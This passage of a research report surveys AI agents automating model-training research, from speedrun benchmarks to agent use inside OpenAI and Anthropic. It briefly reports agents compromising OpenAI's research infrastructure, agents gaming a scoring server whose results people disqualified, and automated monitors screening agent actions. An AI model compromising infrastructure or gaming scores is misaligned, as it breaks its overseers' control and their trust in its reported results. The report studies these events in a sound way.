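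The contest suits agents because each run takes minutes and there is one number to improve. A record run costs about 70 cents, not counting start-up, at the $3.49 per GPU-hour that Zhou and colleagues paid for their four-agent campaign. The public history also shows what people achieved from any given starting point. The main difficulty is that the same program gives a slightly different loss each time. Most remaining improvements are small, so contestants have to average several runs to show that a gain is real.

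### Reproducing known improvements

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat what people had already done. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received the program behind one record and had to match the next. In some runs it also got one or more hints about the human solution, which took the form of pseudocode, a description in plain text or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

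share recovered = (tᵢ − t′) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁),

where tᵢ is the training time of the starting program, tᵢ₊₁ that of the next human record, and t′ that of the agent's program. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 40%.

The researchers combined four models with five search procedures and allowed 20 attempts per task. Without hints, every combination recovered less than 20% on average. The best result was 46%, from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three hints. With only the pseudocode hint, the same model recovered 43%, so the other two hints added little.

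Even when the agents knew what to do, they often could not write the code to do it. One record depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool probably too new for the models to know. With the tool's documentation, o3-mini recovered 6% of that record's speedup, down from 10% without it. In another experiment, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

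Those models are now very old, and later agents implement published ideas much more reliably, as the results below show. Agents still struggle to reproduce long stretches of progress. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that they recover less than 10% of five months of human progress on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which gives them about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU machine without internet access. That figure can't be compared with the 46%, because the 46% is an average over single steps with hints.

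### Five-minute experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, an open-source project that reduces the agent's loop to its simplest form. According to freeCodeCamp (2026), the agent edits the one file it is allowed to change, trains a small GPT model on one GPU for five minutes, and checks the loss. If the loss went down, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version. At five minutes per run, an agent can run nearly 100 experiments in a night.

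A fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model learns more from each step but completes fewer steps, and the final loss shows whether the exchange was worth it. Autoresearch measures the loss in bits per byte,

bpb = −(1/N) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of bytes of text. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable if the way of splitting text into tokens changes.

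Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, gave the same task to nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three proposed experiments and six ran them. All nine could criticise proposals on a shared forum before any training started, and they kept a common list of dead ends. The agents formed three teams, one each for architecture, optimiser and training schedule. The table compares them with a single autoresearch agent using the same model.

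| Starting loss (bpb) | System | Experiments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | AutoScientists | 34 | Reached about 0.978 |
| 0.998 | Single agent | 65 | Reached about 0.978 |
| 0.9777 | AutoScientists | 93 | Kept 7 changes and reached 0.9730 |
| 0.9777 | Single agent | 100 | Kept no changes; best attempt 0.9783 |

The program in the last two rows came from the team's first 50 experiments, which had lowered the loss by 2.0%. The next 93 lowered it by only another 0.5%. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. The team tried a wider range of changes and found, for example, that changing the order of two operations in the attention mechanism helped, which the single agent never tried.

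The seven kept changes were modest. They included different initial weights, a different final learning rate and a compiler setting. One was only a new measurement of the starting program's loss, so at most six were real improvements.

The team also had a better rule for deciding what to keep. Autoresearch's simple rule will accept a useless change that happens to get a lucky run, and every later experiment is then compared with a score that is too good. AutoScientists first estimates the noise from programs that it has run twice:

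σ = √[(1/2n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ,₁ − ℓᵢ,₂)²],

where ℓᵢ,₁ and ℓᵢ,₂ are the two losses of program i and n is the number of such pairs. If three pairs differed by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001, σ would be 0.001. An agent accepts an improvement larger than 2σ immediately. If the improvement is smaller, the agent repeats the run with a different random seed and accepts the change only if both runs beat the current best.

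This is still a fairly weak filter. Suppose a change has no effect and the recorded score of the current best program equals its true average. The change then has about a 2% chance of passing on the first run and a 48% chance of qualifying for a second run, which it would pass half the time. About a quarter of such changes would be accepted. The actual acceptance rate was much lower, at 7 in 93, probably because most changes made the program worse.

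The team also had an advantage in the comparison because it used more tokens than the other system to reason about the same number of training runs. Both systems were scored throughout on one fixed sample of text, so part of the gain may not carry over to other text.

### Records accepted by the maintainers

By April 2026 the speedrun's official history credited AI agents with four records, each together with a human. All four agents were specialised research systems, not ordinary coding assistants:

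- **Hiverge** improved the way the program divides work between GPUs, among other changes (record 32).
- **Locus**, from Intology, combined several steps of the loss calculation into one GPU program (record 60).
- **Aster** made a GPU program use memory more efficiently (record 69).
- **Station** changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter texts (record 72). It also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

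These were real improvements to code that experts had already reworked many times. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look similar. The developers did not disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed the work.

In July METR (2026) published an experiment that filled in some of those gaps. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, and up to five days to improve record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs. After repeating the measurements, METR found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

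METR compared this with the cost of human work. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR settled on roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, per 1%. It then defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress. For example, an agent that gains 1.3% for about $3,300 has a horizon of about $3,300, because a human would cost the same. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Beyond its horizon, an agent was worse value than a person because its progress slowed while human progress stayed steady.

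The human figure is rough, and METR considers its own harness wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. But a cheaper harness would have limited benefit, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements while they still had money to spend.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that feeds text to the GPUs. The agent found this improvement by timing each part of a training step. The maintainer rejected other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the model just before the loss reached 3.28. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

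### Several days on the optimiser track

The speedrun also has a track that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimiser and closely related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. This rules out engineering tricks, so contestants must find ways to make the model learn more from each step.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first attempt in May. The company, which trains models and builds tools for AI research, let GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code work on its idle GPUs for two weeks. The agents completed about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human result at the time. Prime Intellect calls this a record but does not say whether the maintainers accepted it.

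People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. The agents could also read other contestants' submissions, and the central component of Opus's final program, a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, came from one of those submissions.

In August the company repeated the experiment on a larger scale and without internet access. It made 153 attempts with 18 models, each on eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 training steps. By then, the best claim in the contest was 2,600. A result counted only if its average loss over eight runs was below the target by a margin that chance alone would exceed about once in a thousand tries. The table gives the best result for some of the models, in training steps.

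| Model and harness | After 24 hours | Final result | Days | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

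Fable 5 did better without help than either agent had done in May with access to everyone's ideas, which is a large advance in three months. It did not beat the human record, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models that may do so. GPT-5.5 did worse in August than in May, going from 2,950 steps to 3,234. The August run was far shorter, which explains some of the difference, but the result also suggests that GPT-5.5's success in May depended heavily on other people's submissions.

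Prime Agent, in the third row, is Prime Intellect's harness. The agent works in a Python session that stays open for days, so it can build its own tools and keep intermediate results, and it can start other agents to help. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prime Agent* that one run lasted 85.5 hours and produced 19 validated records, which were improvements on the agent's own previous best, not contest records.

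The harness changed how the agents worked more than it changed their results. Kimi K3 ran about three times as many small experiments outside the training program per training run in Prime Agent as it did in Kimi Code. In one Prime Agent experiment, it looked for better coefficients a, b and c for Muon's polynomial. The usual coefficients left the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13, and K3 found some that brought them all within 0.1% of 1. But this more exact version of Muon was no better at training the model. In a real training run, the loss was slightly higher, at 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. K3 used very little compute to find this out.

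Karten and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness had little effect on final records compared with the noise. The two Kimi K3 results in the table differ by 44 steps, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model in the same harness after a day.

### Anthropic's speedup test

Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

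Agents can make one training program 52 times faster but another only 1.5% faster, probably because the second was already much better optimized. Contestants had made the speedrun program about 30 times faster before METR's agents started on it, whereas code that can become 52 times faster must have been very inefficient to begin with. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test also runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of GPUs, so many of the useful tricks will differ from those in large-scale training.

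The human figure is only the time a person needs to reach 4x, and nobody has reported how far an expert would get in a week. The rise from 3x to 52x in eleven months is still good evidence that agents have become much better at finding and combining standard optimisations, but it is weaker evidence about what they can do once those are used up.

### Known ideas, tuned settings and new methods

Progress on these tasks can come from implementing a known idea, tuning settings or inventing a method. Agents have improved most at implementing known ideas. In mid-2025 they often failed to do so even when given pseudocode, but by May 2026 they could take a new optimiser from another contestant's submission, adapt it and combine it with several others. They are also good at tuning, which accounts for most of the gains in METR's experiment and nearly all of those in AutoScientists.

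No agent has clearly invented an important new training method in the speedrun. In May Prime Intellect tried to get two agents to invent one by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, but neither could then improve on the baseline. In August none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every ingredient of the best programs resembled something in the literature. The company is unsure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small, safe steps.

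Agents may be able to speed up training substantially without inventing new methods, at least for a while. METR traced the origin of every human record and found that ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and invented ideas made it only 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply, so an agent that could only import and adapt ideas might have achieved about a 20-fold speedup.

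Importing known ideas gets harder as the supply of them runs down. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates that people spent about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup on invented changes as on imported ones. Agents that cannot invent are therefore most useful on code that experts have not yet optimised. This includes most training code, but probably not the core of a leading company's pretraining program.

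### Whether the gains survive at larger sizes

A faster way to train a tiny model is valuable mainly if it also works on large ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. Muon is the best example of success. It began as the third record in the speedrun, which trains a model with 124 million weights, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it on models with hundreds of billions. But humans invented Muon, and it is one of more than 80 records.

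Many other gains are unlikely to transfer to larger runs. A trick that saves 100 steps at the end of training shortens a 3,000-step run by about 3%, but a million-step run by almost nothing. Changes tuned to the exact loss of 3.28, such as those the maintainer rejected as brittle, are also unlikely to transfer. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR cites, found that the biggest efficiency gains in the history of language models came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A speedrun cannot show which changes have that property, because every run is the same size.

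An experiment outside pretraining gives some reason for caution about the speedrun results, because it shows that agents can do extremely well on a small test and still produce something of limited use at full size. Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

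The most direct test would be to pretrain a model of commercial size using the changes that agents found in the speedrun, but no one seems to have published such a test. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that such methods would scale. A cheaper check is to repeat each change at several model sizes and see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. The speedrun's existing second track, for a model with 350 million weights, would be a reasonable first step, although a model with 350 billion weights would still be a thousand times bigger.

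## Running experiment queues inside AI companies

Few organisations have enough hardware to check whether a change that helps a tiny model also helps a very large one. Researchers at the leading companies run many such experiments at once on shared clusters, and during 2026 they have increasingly handed this work to agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on this, but most cover AI research as a whole and only some directly concern training runs.

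### What managing a queue involves

A researcher who wants to compare five learning rates on three data mixtures at two model sizes needs 30 training runs. The cluster probably can't run them all at once, so some wait in a queue. Someone has to write a configuration for each run, request the right number of GPUs and submit the most informative runs first.

Someone also has to watch the runs. A run can crash, hang without an error message, slow down because of one faulty GPU, or diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't recover. Whoever is watching should stop a diverging run so that the next one can use its GPUs. A crashed run can restart from its last checkpoint, but if the cause was a bug rather than a broken machine, it will crash again. At the end, someone has to collect the results, work out which differences are larger than the noise, and write a summary that others can act on.

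If each run uses eight GPUs for a day, all 30 take 5,760 GPU-hours, or about $20,000 at the price Zhou and colleagues paid. Stopping ten hopeless runs after six hours would save $5,000. But some good recipes start slowly, and stopping one of those could mean missing the experiment's best result.

An agent can do all of this without choosing the goal, the measure or even the recipe. Of the six decisions in the definition of autonomy above, queue management covers recovery from failures and the simpler kind of stopping.

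### Agent time at OpenAI

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, equivalent to about one agent per researcher running around the clock. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

This figure measures activity, though *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as three days of research output. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. If the figure includes time spent waiting for jobs, which took up 87% of session time in the four-agent campaign, it greatly overstates how much work the agents did.

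Use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time per day at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A fairly small group may therefore account for much of the total. OpenAI's count of researchers includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use rose over the same period, but computing capacity also grew a lot, and researchers with more GPUs would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as the number of experiments, because as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will take up more of people's time and delay the rest.

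OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. By the company's definition, the intern completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct the work, and some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, which matters because agents still need help with many tasks that would take a person less than a day.

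### Watching runs and repairing faults

OpenAI sorted its agents' text by research task to see what researchers were delegating. It used Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with marked rises in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text.

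The rise in monitoring shows that researchers trust agents with the task, but it doesn't measure how well they do it, because an agent that checks a run every few minutes writes a lot of text whether or not it catches anything. OpenAI's November update has better evidence on quality. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that agents monitored training runs successfully without human help 79% of the time between August and mid-October. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

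Monitoring probably suits agents because the evidence is mainly logs and numbers, and because agents don't get bored overnight. Still, 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the runs had a fault. If most were healthy, an agent that always reported no problem would also score well. A more useful figure would be the share of real faults that agents catch, including those that leave the loss looking normal, such as the randomly wrong labels that Ding and Zhan's automatic monitor missed.

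Agents also seem good at finding out why a job failed. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

Anthropic describes one case in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

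This is one success that the company chose to publish. Across Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions. The tasks include many kinds of engineering problems, so the rate for broken training jobs could be quite different.

### How often people step in

Success rates in OpenAI's September data had generally risen since January, but a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes.

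For November, OpenAI revised its method and estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks with no intervention at all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these results:

| Time a person would need | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, so the figures don't isolate the agents' improvement. The figures also exclude work that researchers never delegated because they expected an agent to fail.

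By October, agents were running for a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. At the October success rate, a researcher who gives each of four agents a four-to-eight-hour task can expect one or two to finish unaided, so managing the agents is a substantial part of the job. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

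People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They had to make such a decision on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. They shut down the service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused RL for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment.

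A second set of restrictions, on 7 August, applied only to the Astra model. In the following week, the GPU allocation for RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. Because so many other experiments were waiting, restricting one project mostly moved its GPUs to others. Reducing total training therefore requires a limit on the whole cluster, not just on individual runs.

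### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

"Led" corresponds to level 4 on the Epoch AI scale described earlier, so a person still supervised the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measure, none of the work reached level 5, the top of the scale. More than 90% was at least collaborative, so people and Claude shared the task more evenly in roughly two thirds of the work.

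To get the figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level of automation. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by how much human working time they involve.

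Claude could be too generous or too harsh when it rates its own share of the work, and an outsider can't easily check the records. A single threshold can also make gradual progress look sudden. If many tasks moved from just below level 4 to just above it, the index would jump even though the daily work had changed little. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show a 26-fold increase in what Claude can do.

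The index covers all kinds of development work, so it doesn't show that Claude runs a quarter of Anthropic's training experiments. The 26% figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

Supervision can be fairly light. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Much of the checking for dangerous behaviour is automatic. IT之家 reports that one system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. These systems check for harmful actions and may not detect a badly designed experiment.

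Outside evaluators can't share much of the evidence they have seen. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic's project on weak supervision, mentioned above, shows in much more detail how agents manage their own experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues launched nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents from a dashboard that also let people monitor the runs. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could start training jobs at any time. The agents shared findings on a forum and stored copies of their code. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could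 delete them by accident.

The agents had to train Qwen3-4B-Base to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer, with labels only from a much weaker model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. A remote server scored their results by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training with the agents' method. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the two human researchers' PGR of 0.23 would correspond to 64.6% and the agents' 0.97 to 79.4%.

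The agents needed 800 hours of combined work over five days, at about $22 per agent-hour including training costs. Short fine-tuning runs, each under two hours, helped. The human comparison is fairly weak, because the two people spent their seven days tuning four published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit results to the scoring server as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from selecting methods that happened to do well on those particular questions.

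The tests on new subjects are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

How people organised the team mattered a lot. When the nine agents started from the same instructions, they soon converged on a few ideas and ended with a PGR almost three times the human baseline. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point led to faster progress and a higher final score. Prescribing a sequence of steps hurt, because the agents did better when they could run small trials before committing to large ones. But the AutoTrainess workflows raised most scores on PostTrainBench, so whether prescribed steps help probably depends on the agent and on how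 rigid the instructions are.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently never been tested at that scale.

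The reason for the failure is instructive. The method treats the weak model's labels as unreliable evidence and combines them with the strong model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak model, which is right 70% of the time, prefers B. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

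so the method changes the label to A. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the result is 0.30 and the weak model's label stands. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, so a better version might work.

People did slightly more than set the direction, which Anthropic has said was their only meaningful role. They chose the problem, the models and the score, and put substantial effort into datasets that would be hard to game. They also disqualified results that agents had obtained by gaming the score, and chose which method to try on Sonnet 4.

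### Ten alignment failures and a production checkpoint

In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents a wider set of problems, asking them to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model, tested it and tried again. The researchers typically measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks and scored the agent by the share of the gap to a perfect result it closed.

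People set those benchmarks and the rules. They rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities and did not allow Claude to train the model directly on its own good behaviour. A monitoring agent read each proposed method before the job could start. This is useful in a queue because it catches a bad experiment before it uses any GPU time.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents tried more than 150 methods in one run and closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs. Proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The human researchers, 28 across the whole study, had up to eight hours each and couldn't test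 and revise their methods. Much of Claude's advantage may come from being able to run the experiments.

The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated those answers, which produced cleaner training examples.

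The team repeated the experiment on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples, made from simple templates or public datasets.

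This result is much better than the attempt on Sonnet 4 in April, and it shows that an agent can run useful post-training experiments on a model of commercial size. However, the agent only had to improve scores on known failures without lowering scores on a limited set of ability tests, while Anthropic's staff also had to keep the released model free of problems that no benchmark measures. Anthropic did not test whether the agent's improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, so it is unclear whether they would last if developers applied them before the final stages of training.

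## Choosing what to try next

In the experiment just described, Claude Sonnet 5 tried dozens of solutions. This is most useful when the solutions differ in more than their settings, but agents tend to stay close to their first plan. This tendency is the best-documented weakness of agents that train models. In newer results, however, the best models choose some kinds of experiment more efficiently than human experts do.

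### How seldom agents change strategy

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench attempts by 20 combinations of model and harness. It defines a strategy as a training algorithm, a type of data (public, self-generated or mixed) and an order of stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate, the format of the examples or a bug fix, counts as execution.

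Of 3,557 pairs of successive training runs, only 74 (2.1%) differed in strategy. The agents changed the type of data 38 times, the algorithm 35 times and the order of stages once. The 35 algorithm changes came from 16 attempts, and 15 of those changes were returns to SFT.

The first method depended more on the agent than on the task:

| Harness | Usual first method | Share of identified first strategies | Strategy changes between runs |
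|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | LoRA or a similar method | 89.5% | 1.6% |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning | 66.4% | 0.4% |

Claude Code chose full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did in all 28 combinations of test and base model. The harness may contribute to this difference as well as the model. In a separate set of runs, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ran in Claude Code, and all 24 of its completed training runs used full fine-tuning.

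Keeping the same strategy is sensible when it works. On BFCL, the agents in Claude Code never changed strategy, and their trained models averaged 86%. The results on AIME are more worrying because average scores ranged from 0.9% to 4.9%, yet even the agents in Claude Code, which switched most often, kept their strategy in 89% of pairs.

The 2.1% is probably too low, because the researchers could identify the type of data in only 1,401 of the pairs. If the type changed equally often in the rest, the overall rate would be about 3.7%. The definition is also coarse, since switching from one public dataset to a completely different one counts as execution. Agents therefore vary their plans somewhat more than the 2.1% suggests, but still not much.

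### Dividing the shortfall in two

Let V\*(s) be the best score that strategy s could reach with ideal execution, and V\* the best score that any strategy could reach. If an agent keeps its first strategy, s₁, and ends with a score of V, its shortfall is

V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V].

The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best possible score on a test is 70, the best possible with SFT is 60, and an agent that uses only SFT gets 45. The strategy gap is then 10 points and the execution gap is 15. The agent could recover the 15 points with better data formatting and tuning, but it would have to change its method to recover the other 10.

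In practice nobody knows V\* or V\*(s₁), because finding them would mean trying everything. Experiments can only suggest which gap is larger.

### Experience, reasoning and a human decision

Lim and colleagues then tested three explanations for the lack of strategy changes. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, had ten hours on four A800 GPUs to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for GSM8K, HumanEval or AIME.

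Because the agent might have lacked experience, the researchers gave it a permanent experiment journal, a library of skills condensed from 908 documents about training software, and a second agent that diagnosed checkpoints and suggested improvements. With this help, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official instruct release, compared with 48.6% without it. Two thirds of the gain came from HumanEval, where the score rose from 32.0% to 62.8%.

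The agent still kept to its strategy. In the one run per test that the researchers examined closely, it adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, 11 of the 14 diagnoses recommended RL, but the agent wrote the RL scripts without ever running them and trained 14 variants with SFT instead. On AIME, it was already using GRPO and three times ignored advice to add a round of SFT, so it seems to favour whatever method it is already using.

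The 0 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a suggestion was counted again every time the second agent repeated it. If an agent refused the same idea in ten successive diagnoses, that would add ten to the total.

More reasoning didn't lead to new strategies either. The agent with the extra tools used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the one without. On GSM8K, about 90% of its improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, it solved one more problem with about 14 million extra tokens, which could be luck. These results show diminishing returns, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the extra tokens came with extra tools.

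Finally, on AIME, a human reviewer told the agent before training to spend most of its budget on RL instead of SFT. The agent carried out the new plan competently and skipped a short SFT stage after finding that the base model didn't need it. But it stuck to RL just as firmly, even though most of the later training runs scored zero.

The researchers also took one finished run per test, returned to a checkpoint partway through, and compared three ways of continuing within the same remaining time:

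| Continuation | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice (SFT) | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider its strategy | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named method, mainly RL | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The instruction to switch methods added 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. A general instruction to reconsider did not help, because the agent chose SFT again all three times. The researchers picked the checkpoints and the alternative methods after seeing how the original runs ended, which a supervisor could not do during a run.

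### How reliable the execution is

Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute reliably and that the main constraint is strategy. Their data only partly support this. Only 900 of the 1,338 attempts included a training run, defined as a command that started to update a model's weights. Agents that fail to start training in about a third of their attempts do not execute reliably. The 20 combinations included weak models, though, so the best agents probably did better.

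The journal, skills and diagnoses closed another 26.5% of the gap to the instruct release, which the researchers credit to better execution.

The three restarted runs were also unusually poor. The GSM8K run had ended at 47.8%, while other agents with the same tools averaged 77.3%. Switching to RL raised it to 65.2%, still below that average. On HumanEval, the switch raised the score to 62.8%, the average for agents with the tools. One of those agents had reached the same score using only SFT. The human instruction clearly improved two weak runs, but better execution might have done as much.

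A small fix sometimes achieves more than a new strategy. GLM-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B twice for AIME. The first model solved one of the 30 problems and the second solved two. The agent then noticed that a configuration file was cutting off answers after 2,048 tokens. With that limit corrected, each model solved seven.

### Four agents and one dataset

A team of agents doesn't necessarily search more widely than a single agent. The four Athanor agents settled on the same main data source within the first hour. According to Zhou and colleagues, they looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and none ran a controlled comparison between their main source and another.

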